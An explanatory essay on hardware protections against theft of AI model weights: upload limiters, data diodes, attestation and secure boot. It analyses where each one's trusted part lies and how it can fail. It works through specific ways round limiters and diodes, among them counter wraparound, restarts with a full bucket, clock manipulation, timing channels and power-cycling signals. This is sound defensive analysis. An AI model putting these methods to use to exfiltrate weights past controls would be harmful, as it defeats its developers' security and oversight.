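# Whether hardware-enforced protections move vulnerabilities into firmware and silicon

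## What a hardware-enforced protection relies on

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. A hardware-enforced protection is a security rule applied by a physical link, a circuit or a separate device, so it does not depend on the software of the system it guards. Proposals for guarding weights include egress limiters, which cap how much data can leave a network in a given time, and data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. They also include attestation, in which hardware signs a record of the code and configuration it is running.

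These protections should still hold after an intruder has taken over the servers. But the devices consist of chips, code and usually a way to change the code, any of which can have bugs or backdoors. Depending on what is inside it, such a device may make the weights safer or only give the attacker a different thing to break.

### Why server software is not enough

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on much of the world's cloud infrastructure, has more than 40 million lines of code. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an automated pipeline of AI agents against it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run cost about $1.2 million and confirmed 948 flaws that each let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The agents audited only about 7% of the code, the security-relevant parts that such a user can reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s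 upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

These are the company's own figures, and all 948 flaws require an attacker to already have some access to the machine. That is limited reassurance for a server that holds weights. OpenAI's researchers advise treating a low-privilege account on an unpatched system as equivalent to full control when the attacker is well resourced. Defenders also benefit from these discoveries. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. The kernel may become safer, but people guarding weights today can't assume that it already is.

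This makes a rule that does not depend on the kernel appealing. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a cap on uploads might prevent theft even if attackers "totally compromised" the servers that run the model, because weights are very large files and the cap is relatively simple to enforce. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, also calls for a physical bandwidth limit that works when other measures fail.

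*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that an exploit that compromises firmware will probably also defeat any control within it, whereas hardware can have a smaller attack surface and is harder to alter. Several of the co-authors work for AMD, Arm, Cisco, IBM and Intel, which sell such hardware. The argument is still sound, but the hardware root has a smaller attack surface only if its codebase is small.

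### The trusted part

The trusted part of a protection, usually called its trusted computing base, is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The definition in NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* explains that "trusted" means a component is critical to security, not that the component is secure.

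An egress limiter caps how much data a cluster of servers can send to the internet. Without one, keeping the model's weights inside the building depends on the kernel, the network drivers, the software that serves the model and every administrator's account. With one, the cap depends on the circuit or program that counts bytes, the stored value of the limit, whoever can change that value, and the absence of any other way out of the building. This list is much shorter, but the protection is also narrower, because the limiter can cap the number of bytes sent per day but cannot distinguish weights from other data.

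A protection that relies on only a few things can still have one fatal error. Redwood Research therefore suggests putting several separate monitors on the same cable, some of them from entirely different manufacturing processes in case one process has introduced a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must defeat two limiters, each with a 10% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both limiters fail is 1%. Adding a 5% chance of a single defect that defeats both, because they share a chip, a design or a software tool, raises the total to about 6%. Most of that risk comes from the shared defect, so a second device adds much less protection if it is a copy of the first.

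### The layers of a device

A device such as a limiter has several layers, and each can fail in its own way. Some devices lack some of these layers; a simple optical link, for example, may have no firmware.

| Layer | What it is | What can go wrong | Repair in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical link | Cable or fibre, with its transmitters and receivers | A second path that the designers overlooked; a part that can send where it should only receive | By hand: a technician rewires it or replaces parts |
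| Fixed circuit | Logic that the manufacturer generates from source code called RTL (register-transfer level) | A design error, repeated in every chip; a hardware backdoor, which is a hidden function that someone put there deliberately | None for the circuit itself; firmware can sometimes avoid the faulty function |
| FPGA bitstream | The configuration file that sets the circuit of an FPGA, a chip that takes its circuit after manufacture | A design error; an attacker who loads a different file, and with it a different circuit | A new file, unless the flaw is in the fixed circuitry that loads and checks the file |
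| Boot ROM | The first code a chip runs, which nobody can replace after manufacture | An error in the check on the next piece of code, so that an attacker takes over before later checks run | None short of a new chip |
| Firmware and microcode | Software stored in a device that starts it or runs its processors; low-level instructions inside a processor | Programming errors, missing permission checks, malicious code | An update, for as long as the vendor issues them |
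| Management interface | A port, a web page or a small separate computer for administration | A weak password or a missing login check, after which an intruder simply changes the settings | Usually an update; the owner may also be able to disconnect it |
| Update-signing key | The vendor's secret key for signing new firmware | Theft, after which the thief's firmware passes as genuine | Only if devices can stop accepting the old key and take a new one |

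In *MJOLNIR*, a paper on AI agents that audit security chips, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) want flaws in boot ROM or RTL found before release because they persist in every deployed device. Making the same code replaceable would allow repairs, but it could also let an attacker replace it. Bartock and colleagues note that an attacker can overwrite a foundation built only in firmware, while an unchangeable one may be impossible to patch. They advise keeping the foundation as small as possible. This makes an unfixable mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

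A firmware flaw can be a missing check rather than the kind of memory error familiar from ordinary software. Firmware for Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, once accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address supplied with the command. MacDonald and colleagues explain that this could let a caller read or write memory it had no right to access. The firmware carried out these unauthorized commands without crashing or corrupting itself.

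Malicious code in firmware can also be very hard to remove. LoJax, malware that became known in August 2018, infected the firmware that starts a computer. It survived reinstallation of the operating system, and standard virus scans did not detect it. Bartock and colleagues say such attacks are rare but increasing, and that recovering from them in a cloud often means rebuilding or replacing servers one by one, which can take weeks.

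The last two layers in the table matter because an attacker can exploit them even if the enforcing circuit works correctly. Someone who reaches a limiter's management interface can raise the limit, and the counter will then enforce the higher limit. Someone with the signing key can ship replacement firmware that the device accepts as legitimate. Redwood Research suggests leaving internet connectivity out of its monitors and attaching a display for staff to read.

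### Secure boot, root of trust and attestation

The standard way to know which code a device is running is secure boot, a chain of signature checks that starts with a public key. The manufacturer fixes this key in the chip, either in ROM or in memory that can be written only once. When the chip starts, its boot ROM uses the key to check the vendor's signature on the next piece of firmware, and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way. In Caliptra, the chain runs from the ROM to a small first stage of replaceable code and then to the main firmware. The chip or circuit block at the start of the chain is called the root of trust. All later checks rely on it, and no earlier step checks it.

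The second element is measurement. To measure a piece of code is to compute its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the code changes at all. Each stage measures the next before handing over control. Many servers store the results in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip whose registers do not accept direct overwriting. A new measurement *m* changes the old register value *r* to

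*r′* = hash(*r* followed by *m*)

so code that runs later can add to the record but cannot put back an earlier value. Caliptra goes further and derives secret keys from the measurements together with a secret unique to the device. Altered firmware therefore receives different keys.

The device then signs its measurements with a key that should never leave the hardware, and sends the result to a verifier on another machine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) sets out how RFC 9334, which describes an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture for this exchange, separates the roles. The verifier compares the measurements with known-good values and relies on a statement from the hardware vendor about the device and its keys. It then passes its finding to a relying party, which decides what to do. *SoK* (2025), a study of isolated virtual machines in public clouds, stresses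 that the relying party applies its own policy in making this decision. For model weights, the decision could be whether to release the decryption key. Unlike secure boot, which blocks unapproved code on the device, attestation only produces a report, so it protects nothing until somebody acts on that report.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) notes that the device "cannot, by signing, make a measurement true", so a valid signature does not prove that the measurements are accurate. The verifier will detect altered code if the device reports its measurements correctly. It has no such defence against an attacker who has extracted the signing key or controls the code that takes the measurements, because that attacker can produce a signed list of the expected values. Even accurate measurements that match the expected values show only that the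 expected code was loaded, and that code may have an undiscovered flaw.

The verifier is also part of what must be trusted, and it is ordinary software on a different computer, so a flaw in it can defeat a hardware-based guarantee. It must check that each report is fresh, normally by sending the device a random number that must come back inside the signed statement. Without this check, an attacker could replay a report from before the break-in. The gap mentioned in the paper's title concerns this check in reference code for Veraison, an open-source verifier. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, though the paper argues that the finding does not depend on that.

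### Four meanings of "moving the vulnerability"

People who say that hardware protections merely move the vulnerability may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. We can tell them apart by comparing what the rule relied on before the device was installed with what it relies on afterwards.

Enforcing a rule in hardware may remove the flaw entirely. If one end of a fibre has only a light source and the other only a sensor, no bug in the server's network code can send data backwards along it. More often, the rule still depends on logic that could be wrong, but there is far less of it, and a reviewer may be able to read it all. A serious bug is then less likely, but a single one can still defeat the protection.

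A flaw has moved when the same kind of weakness appears in another layer, such as a missing permission check in the device's firmware instead of the server's. An attacker then needs different skills but gains as much as before. The protection may also add a new target, such as a management port, a vendor's signing key or a privileged chip on the server board.

More than one of these can be true of the same product. An FPGA-based limiter, for example, shrinks the trusted part but adds a bitstream that someone might replace. How much the addition matters depends on what the device can do. If a limiter that can only pass or block traffic fails, the owner is about as exposed as they would have been without it, provided they did not relax other defences because of it. A chip that can read the server's memory or rewrite its firmware adds more risk, since an attacker who controls it may gain more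 than they could by exploiting the server's own flaws.

### Five questions for each case

Vendors use the word "hardware" loosely, and reports of flaws tend to give a severity score without explaining what it means for the rule the protection is meant to enforce. Asking the same five questions about each documented case makes the cases comparable.

1. Which component enforced the rule? A box sold as a hardware protection may leave the decision to firmware, or to a program on an ordinary processor inside it.
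2. Where did the flaw lie? It may have been in the enforcing component or in something next to it, such as the management page or the update process.
3. What access did the attacker need? Some flaws require a soldering iron or a position in the factory. Others are open to anyone who controls the server, and that is exactly the intruder the device was supposed to stop.
4. Could the owner repair it in the field? An available update counts for little if nobody installs it, and a flaw in boot ROM may last as long as the chip.
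5. Did failure leave the path open or closed? A limiter that crashes and blocks all traffic costs the owner some service, while one that crashes and passes everything may cost the weights. Failing closed has its own price, because an attacker who can trigger the crash can shut the service down at will, and staff under pressure to restore it may run a cable around the box.

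## Capping the data that can leave a system holding model weights

Model weights are very large files, while most of what a model sends to its users is short text. A company could therefore limit how fast data leaves its servers so that copying the weights would take months, and still answer its customers. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument for Redwood Research in 2024, though he assumed the basic idea was already well known. He wrote that he is not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He guessed that there was a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that compressing and limiting uploads would at least be a useful defence.

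### Large weights and small outputs

If the servers send out less data over a model's working life than the weights contain, nobody can upload the weights through their network link, even by taking over all of its traffic. If they send out more, a thief could upload the weights, but only by taking over a large share of the traffic for a long time without anyone noticing. The value of a cap therefore depends mostly on how much text a model writes compared with the size of its weights. Greenblatt calls this ratio the main uncertainty in his proposal.

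His estimate starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that a training budget is best spent using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. If a company's best model processed vastly more text in use than in training, the company should have spent more on training it. Lifetime use should therefore stay within ten or a hundred times the training text, and could be less. Much of that text is prompts, which don't have to leave the system. Redwood Research concludes that a model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters.

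This reasoning is loose, since 20 tokens per parameter is already a factor of more than ten. It also fails for the cheaper models that companies keep small because they expect to run them heavily. Greenblatt concedes that the scheme may protect those models less well or cost more.

Compression could make up much of the difference. In the design he sketches, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft would matter much less, runs both there and in an outer data centre that serves users. The company trains the weak model to imitate the strong one. For each token of the strong model's reply, the weak model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *p* bits to encode a token to which the weak model gave probability *p*. A token given a 50% probability takes one bit, and one given 93% takes about a tenth of a bit.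 The outer data centre uses its copy of the weak model to decode the reply, then passes it on.

Fabien Roger tested part of this for the post. He fine-tuned a large model on question-and-answer data, trained a smaller one on the large model's answers, and measured how well the smaller one predicted further answers. The result was below one bit per token and improved as the models grew. Redwood Research still thought that reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictable text. The test used small research models and answers generated without randomness, which are easier to predict than much of what a commercial service sends.

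Greenblatt also cites a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 GB, so a thief who could use all that capacity could take 1 TB of weights in less than two days. Compressed to one bit per token, the same text needs about 17 GB a day, and at 0.1 bits per token it needs less than 2 GB. Those volumes date from 2024 and have almost certainly grown. A company with a large public service could therefore hardly set a tight cap without compression.

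The compression software is complicated, but it doesn't have to be trusted. An intruder who rewrites it can send stolen weights in place of replies, but the limiter still counts every bit, regardless of content.

A system can also upload less data by not sending out everything it generates. When it drafts several answers and picks the best, it can keep the rejected drafts inside, along with most of the model's intermediate reasoning. Researchers who need huge volumes of output could work in an adjoining data centre that has its own upload limit.

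A thief could use compression too, shrinking the weights before sending them. Someone who controls the servers could also run the model where it is. Greenblatt considers that probably much less bad than losing the weights, and hopes the owner would eventually notice. He also suggests regularly reordering the model's internal units. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, but pieces copied before and after a reordering won't fit together without extra work or uploads.

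### Anthropic's egress controls

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, its May 2025 report on a new tier of safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the environments that hold its model weights. The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. Anthropic called this the more experimental of its new measures. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before being detected, so they were evidently not that low in May 2025. The work also had an immediate benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why before they could set any limit.

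Neither the account nor Anthropic's shorter public announcement, which describes the control in nearly the same words, specifies whether hardware or software enforces the limit. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "network-level restrictions" that make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and more conspicuous. These could equally be a dedicated device on the cable, a setting in a switch, or a rule in a cloud provider's software. Anthropic's controls are therefore evidence that a developer finds upload limits workable to some degree, but not evidence about limits enforced in hardware. The report also states that the safeguards are not meant to stop state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws, and these are the attackers most likely to target the limiter itself.

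More recent plans concern isolation. In May 2026 Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, without giving much attention to matching physical controls, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The public roadmap does not mention egress limits, but this is weak evidence about whether Anthropic uses them, because the company removes some details about its protections before publication.

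The October update also describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could help a limiter, because an intruder who puts stolen data into fake replies would be sending text that the model did not produce. Anthropic presents the prototype as a general way to protect the integrity of its output.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft is more specific about the kind of enforcement. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that can read the weights inside a Weight Enclave, a separate network within a single building that runs only pre-approved code. They apply a "physical bandwidth limitation" to everything that leaves the enclave and call for hardware-enforced rate limiting with "deterministic throughput caps", along with monitoring and traffic analysis.

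The draft doesn't specify a limit or a type of device. Each organisation is to choose its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. According to the draft, the control assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and an organisation needs a different control where this isn't so. To keep outputs small, the draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its replies, combining results before sending them, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

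An enclave's outbound link leads to the rest of the SL5 network, which has no external connections either. A thief who defeats the limiter therefore still has to get the weights out of that larger network. This is a better place for the limiter than directly between the servers and the internet, where Redwood Research's proposal puts it.

However, the draft allows a second route out, because transfers too large for the cap are to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. These drives bypass the limiter, and the secrecy of their contents depends on the encryption keys and on whoever carries the drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, and list this as an open question. A company under pressure to train this way would have a strong reason to raise the cap.

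### How much time a cap buys

Copying weights of size *W* over a link with rate *r* takes time *W*/*r*. For 1 TB, this gives the following times.

| Outbound rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s, a fast data-centre link | 80 seconds |

With a working limiter set to 100 kB/s, the owner has almost four months to notice the theft. If a flaw disables the limiter and the link behind it is fast, the owner has 80 seconds, because all of the benefit comes from the limiter.

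The 116 days can also shrink or grow while the limiter works perfectly. Suppose the thief compresses the weights by a factor *k* and can use a fraction *f* of the capped traffic, because the rest has to carry genuine replies if nobody is to notice. The time is then

*T* = *W* / (*k* · *f* · *r*)

Compressing the weights fourfold cuts the time needed to steal them from 116 days to 29. If the thief can use only a tenth of the outgoing traffic, the theft takes 289 days even with that compression.

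If ten data centres each hold a copy of the weights behind their own 100 kB/s limiter, a thief can take a different tenth from each and finish in 12 days, ten times as fast as from a single site. The SL5 draft allows several enclaves at different facilities, so their limits have to be set together.

A limit of 100 kB/s allows 8.6 GB a day, about half of what OpenAI's reported 2024 output would need at one bit per token. The table's second row is therefore ambitious for a service of that size. It may be quite comfortable for a model that a company uses only for its own research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

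### Three ways to build a limiter

There is no known public attack on a deployed weight limiter, and no known independent audit of one. Anthropic has said that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its new safeguards and suggested improvements, but it did not publish their findings or say what they concluded about the egress controls. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because few such devices may exist and their owners have reasons not to disclose attacks. The faults described here are therefore only possible ones, but similar faults are familiar from other digital equipment.

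#### A link with a low physical rate

The simplest limiter is a link that can't exceed the intended rate. A serial line that carries one million symbols a second, at ten symbols per byte, delivers 100 kB/s. It has no counter or stored limit. Greenblatt wanted upload cables to have a maximum speed of this kind, so that copying the weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed.

But a link may be slow only because someone configured it to be. On many computers, software sets the speed of a serial port by writing a value into a register, and a gigabit network port set to 10 Mbit/s can still run at full speed. An intruder who controls the server can change the setting back and send 1 TB in a little over two hours. The limit is physical only if a device outside the server imposes it, such as a repeater with its own fixed clock that reads each symbol as 0 or 1 and sends it on.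 The repeater also prevents someone who controls the equipment at both ends from using more than two voltage levels to send several bits per symbol, which a plain wire would allow.

The drawback is that the link can't save unused capacity for a busy hour, so replies queue when demand is high. Raising the limit requires changing parts by hand, which also prevents an intruder from raising it remotely.

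#### An FPGA that counts bytes

A counting circuit can allow short bursts and still enforce a long-run limit. The usual rule is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permissions to send a byte and have nothing to do with tokens of text. The bucket holds at most *b* permissions and refills at *r* per second. If *L* is the current level, then after a time Δ*t*

*L* becomes the smaller of *b* and *L* + *r* · Δ*t*

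and a packet of *n* bytes may leave only if *n* ≤ *L*, after which the circuit subtracts *n* from *L*. Over any period of *t* seconds, at most *b* + *r* · *t* bytes can get out. With a refill rate of 100 kB/s and a bucket of 10 MB, the allowance for bursts adds less than two minutes' worth of data to what a thief could take over the entire 116 days.

The rule fits in a few lines, but those lines can still contain a bug. Suppose the level is an unsigned 32-bit number, and two packets arriving together both pass the check before the circuit subtracts either. The level drops below zero and wraps around to nearly its maximum, giving the thief credit for about 4.3 GB. Repeating this 233 times releases 1 TB.

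Restarts can be as bad if the bucket starts full. A designer might make the bucket large enough for a full day's allowance, 8.64 GB, and start it full so that service resumes quickly after a power cut. An intruder who can restart the device once a minute then gets a day's allowance every minute, and copying out the weights takes about two hours instead of 116 days. Starting with an empty bucket prevents this.

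Some commercial network devices also contain a relay that connects the input directly to the output when the device loses power, so that the network stays up. In a limiter, that relay would let data leave without a cap whenever the limiter lost power.

The circuit also has to count the addressing information around the text in each packet, or a thief can hide data there. Data conveyed through the timing of packets is harder to count. An intruder who chooses one of 16 moments to send each packet conveys four extra bits per packet, or 500 bytes a second at 1,000 packets a second. At that rate, 1 TB takes 63 years. Redwood Research also expects such side channels to be negligible, but cautions that this might require keeping the computers that operate the cable out of the attacker's control. In that case, those computers have to be trusted as well as the limiter.

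#### A microcontroller running firmware

A microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory, can apply the same token-bucket rule in a short program. More people can read such a program than can read a circuit description. But the program also needs start-up code, a driver for the network port and usually some libraries from the chip's vendor, and a memory error in any of these may let a malformed packet take over the device. If someone configures it to, the network hardware may also copy packets from one port to the other without involving the program, and the program then won't count them.

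A slow microcontroller has an advantage over a fast FPGA because its network port limits how quickly data can leave, even if an intruder takes complete control of it. At a maximum of 100 Mbit/s, sending 1 TB takes at least 22 hours. An FPGA with slow transceivers, the parts that drive the cable, has the same advantage. Choosing slow parts costs little and limits the damage that any logic error can do.

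| Possible fault | Low-rate link | FPGA that counts bytes | Microcontroller with firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter overflow | No counter | Possible; a proof can exclude it | Possible, along with memory errors in surrounding code |
| Reset | Resumes at the same rate | Bucket may start full | The same; the port may also pass packets before the program starts |
| Writable settings | Only if the speed is a setting | Refill rate and bucket size, unless the circuit fixes them | Usually values in rewritable memory |
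| Management port | Not needed | A connector for loading the configuration; any other is optional | A debugging connector, sometimes a network page |
| Update path | Someone replaces parts | New bitstream | New firmware |
| Uncounted traffic | Timing, extra signal levels | Packet headers, control messages, timing | The same, and packets the network hardware forwards by itself |

All three designs require trusting less than relying on the servers' own software does. The low-rate link requires the least trust and adds almost nothing new to protect, provided its rate limit is physical. The FPGA adds a bitstream that must be protected. The microcontroller moves some of the old problem into its firmware, because it runs network code, and memory errors in such code are a main reason for distrusting the servers.

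Redwood Research proposes monitors that would sit on a splitter in the fibre, where they could measure traffic but not stop it. On a 100 Gbit/s link, the weights would be gone before anyone could walk over and read the display, so these monitors make sense behind a slow link or with an automatic cut-off.

### What a proof can establish

A token-bucket circuit is small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. For the limiter, the properties to prove are that the level *L* always stays between 0 and *b*, and that no packet leaves unless *L* is at least the packet's size.

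The proof goes by induction. After a reset the level is 0, so the property holds. A refill never takes the level above *b*, because the rule keeps the smaller of the two values. A departing packet never takes it below 0, because the circuit has already checked that *n* ≤ *L*. If each clock tick preserves the property, it holds forever, and the bound of *b* + *r* · *t* bytes follows. A 40-bit counter has about a trillion values, too many to try in every combination with everything else in the circuit, but a solver can check each step for all of them at once without listing them. The overflow described above would make a step of the proof fail. The proof would not catch the restart fault, because a full bucket is still within the permitted range. To catch that fault, the designer has to add a second property, such as that the level is 0 after every reset.

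This kind of assurance isn't achievable for a modern server, which is a good reason to enforce the data cap in a small circuit. But the proof doesn't cover everything an owner wants guaranteed.

A proof shows that the design meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If it defines "bytes sent" as the contents of packets and omits the headers, the circuit will provably enforce the wrong limit. The proof also doesn't cover a second cable, or settings that an administrator may legitimately change.

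A less obvious gap is that the circuit measures time only in ticks of its clock. If it permits one more byte every 1,000 ticks of a 100 MHz clock, the limit is 100 kB/s. If someone can double the clock's speed, the limit also doubles, yet the proof remains valid. A designer should therefore avoid taking the clock from the incoming network signal, which some communication circuits do.

Engineers usually verify the source code (RTL). Synthesis software then turns that code into a network of logic gates and, for an FPGA, into a bitstream. An error or backdoor in this software can produce a circuit that differs from the verified one. A second tool can check that the gates match the source code, but the owner then has to trust that tool. FPGA makers often keep the bitstream format secret, so outsiders have difficulty checking the final file.

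Thiergart and colleagues, writing about AI accelerators, warn that anyone able to modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. The same is true of a limiter's chip. Limiters don't need the newest chips, so they can use older, simpler ones that are easier to inspect.

### Two limiters in series

An owner who worries about what the proof leaves out may want to add a second limiter from a different maker on the same cable, so that all outgoing data has to pass through both. Redwood Research thinks limiting outgoing data is simple enough that a company could build many redundant systems from scratch. Redundancy is a good answer to the worry, but how much it helps depends on what the two devices have in common.

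In the earlier illustration, two limiters with a 10% chance each of a usable flaw failed together 1% of the time if their flaws were independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of each limiter's flaws are common-cause, so that a single one defeats both devices. Writing *p* for the 10% and *β* for the shared fifth, the chance of a joint failure is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

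or about 2.6%. That is still almost four times better than a single limiter. But three quarters of the remaining risk now comes from shared flaws, and a third limiter with the same shared flaws would only lower the total to about 2.1%. If half the flaws are shared, two limiters fail together 5.3% of the time. None of these percentages is a measurement, and nobody has published data from which to estimate them for real limiters.

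Using devices from different makers doesn't guarantee a small *β*. The makers may buy the same FPGA, use the same synthesis software or license the same ready-made block of network circuitry. They may also work from the same written requirements, and if those omit packet headers, both devices will let the headers through even if neither has a flaw. The devices may also share an administrator account, and an attacker who steals it can defeat both by changing their settings, without exploiting a flaw in either.

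Even limiters with nothing in common can fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests, because the same attacker faces both. Suppose half of all attackers cannot break any limiter, and the other half have a 20% chance of breaking each one independently. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of breaking one limiter is 10%, so multiplication gives 1% for breaking two. But the stronger half have a 4% chance of breaking both, which makes the true average 2%. For an owner who expects only strong attackers, the figure is 4%.

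Where an encrypted link connects two facilities, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two network encryptors in series from different suppliers, following what the US National Security Agency calls the "Rule of Two". The rule is meant to protect against flaws specific to one supplier, whether in firmware, hardware design, or the handling of keys or network protocols. It does not cover the bandwidth limiter, but a more general control in the draft calls for diverse suppliers of critical components where feasible, and an organisation could apply that control to limiters. Since the draft treats the limiter as the last barrier when everything else has failed, it would make sense to extend the two-supplier rule to it explicitly.

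According to the NIST text that rule builds on, more diversity also adds complexity and management overhead, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Two limiters need two sets of settings and two update processes. They also cause more outages, since either device can stop the traffic. If each wrongly blocks it 1% of the time, the pair does so about 2% of the time.

Two limiters that work in different ways may be a better pairing than two counters from different makers. A slow serial line with its own repeater has no counter that could overflow or restart incorrectly, and a counting circuit behind it can enforce a daily total, which the line alone does not. An attacker who breaks the counter is still limited to the line's physical rate, so the owner keeps most of the 116 days.

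## One-way links enforced by optics or by logic

Unlike a limiter, which has to count the data it lets out, a data diode lets nothing through in one direction, so it doesn't need to count. Defence networks and power plants already use such links to keep secrets in or intruders out. But vendors sell different devices under this name. Some have no return path, while others have one and use a circuit or a program to block data on it.

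### How an optical diode works

The Fox DataDiode, a Dutch product, is an aluminium box that passes data from an upstream network to a downstream one. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes the path the data takes. Light from the upstream network arrives over a fibre and strikes a photocell, which turns it into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box and drives a light source, whose light leaves over another fibre. For data to travel the other way, the box would need a part at the downstream port that turns light into an electrical signal, and a connection from that part to the upstream port.

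In a textbook data diode, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode has extra parts at both ends. Its upstream port also sends light back, because the upstream network will not transmit without an ordinary two-way link. Its downstream end also includes a receiver, but Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, notes that the receiver's electrical output is not connected to anything. A Danish plug-in module is closer to the textbook design. According to *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, 2025), its input port has a light receiver and cannot emit light.

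The Fox box has no firmware, software, memory, programmable logic or settings. An attacker therefore has no bitstream to replace, no management page to log in to and no signing key to steal. Here the hardware removes the weakness rather than moving it. A power cut also closes the path, since the light source goes dark.

The remaining risks lie outside the box, in a second cable between the networks and in the power supply. If an intruder on the downstream network can switch the box off and on, the light that the upstream port sends back goes off and on too, and an accomplice upstream can read the flashes as ones and zeros. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that nobody can control from the downstream network.

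### Which way the diode points

A diode that protects model weights from theft has to point inward, toward the weights, so that training data, software updates and prompts can come in but nothing can go out.

Many industrial diodes only let data out. A power plant, for example, can send readings to an outside monitoring centre, which cannot send commands back. This protects the plant from interference but does not keep its data secret. The faster Fox model runs at 10 Gbit/s, so 1 TB of weights could leave through such a diode in about 13 minutes. The diode would stop an outsider from breaking in over that link, but it would not stop an insider, or malicious code that arrived another way, from sending the weights out.

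An inward diode also blocks the model's replies, so it suits a system that only receives data, such as an archive of old weights. A model that answers customers needs an outbound link, which the diode can't protect.

### What an EAL7 certificate covers

The strongest public evidence for optical diodes comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which states what the product does and what it assumes about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thorough the check was, not how much the product claims to do. A plus sign after the level marks extra requirements.

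The Fox and Arbit diodes both have EAL7 certificates with additions. EAL7 requires the vendor to supply a formal model of the security rule and a formal high-level design, and the laboratory to look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could use. This is feasible for a diode because it has few parts and only one rule. Riscure, the laboratory that evaluated the Fox diode, spent ten days on its tests, all on attacks that disturb the device physically. Its staff measured how much of a signal from the unconnected receiver leaked towards the power supply. Ton reports that no signal from the downstream network could reach the other ports. Riscure's full report is confidential, so outsiders can't check the measurements.

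The certificates depend on the buyer taking several precautions. Ton calls the Fox diode "critically dependent" on its delivery process and surroundings. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified the Arbit module on the condition that a trained person installs it, nobody unauthorised can touch it and its power supply stays within 5% of 3.3 volts. The vendor must also deliver it in person. Even under these conditions, the certificate doesn't guarantee that data sent into the module will come out the other end. The certificate expires in February 2031 because attacks improve, and BSI states that it is not an endorsement.

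TrustCB's *Certificate NSCIB-CC-2300039-01.1*, which now lists Sentyron as the Fox diode's developer, is recognized internationally only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 under a European agreement. Foreign governments need not accept the part of the evaluation above those levels.

Most installations need computers on either side of the diode, and neither certificate covers them. Arbit sells transfer software for these computers, but the software is optional and not part of the evaluated device.

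### Proxies and their flaws

Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. No confirmation can come back across a diode, so a TCP connection cannot start. *Harden your industrial control systems (ICS)* (2023), NCC Group's product page for the Fox diode, describes proxy servers as the solution. The proxy on the sending side confirms receipt itself, unpacks the data and sends it across in a protocol that expects no reply. The proxy on the receiving side opens a new connection to the destination. This proxy can't request lost packets again, so Dahlstrom and Taylor, in *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes*, use software that adds redundant data so the receiver can rebuild what is missing.

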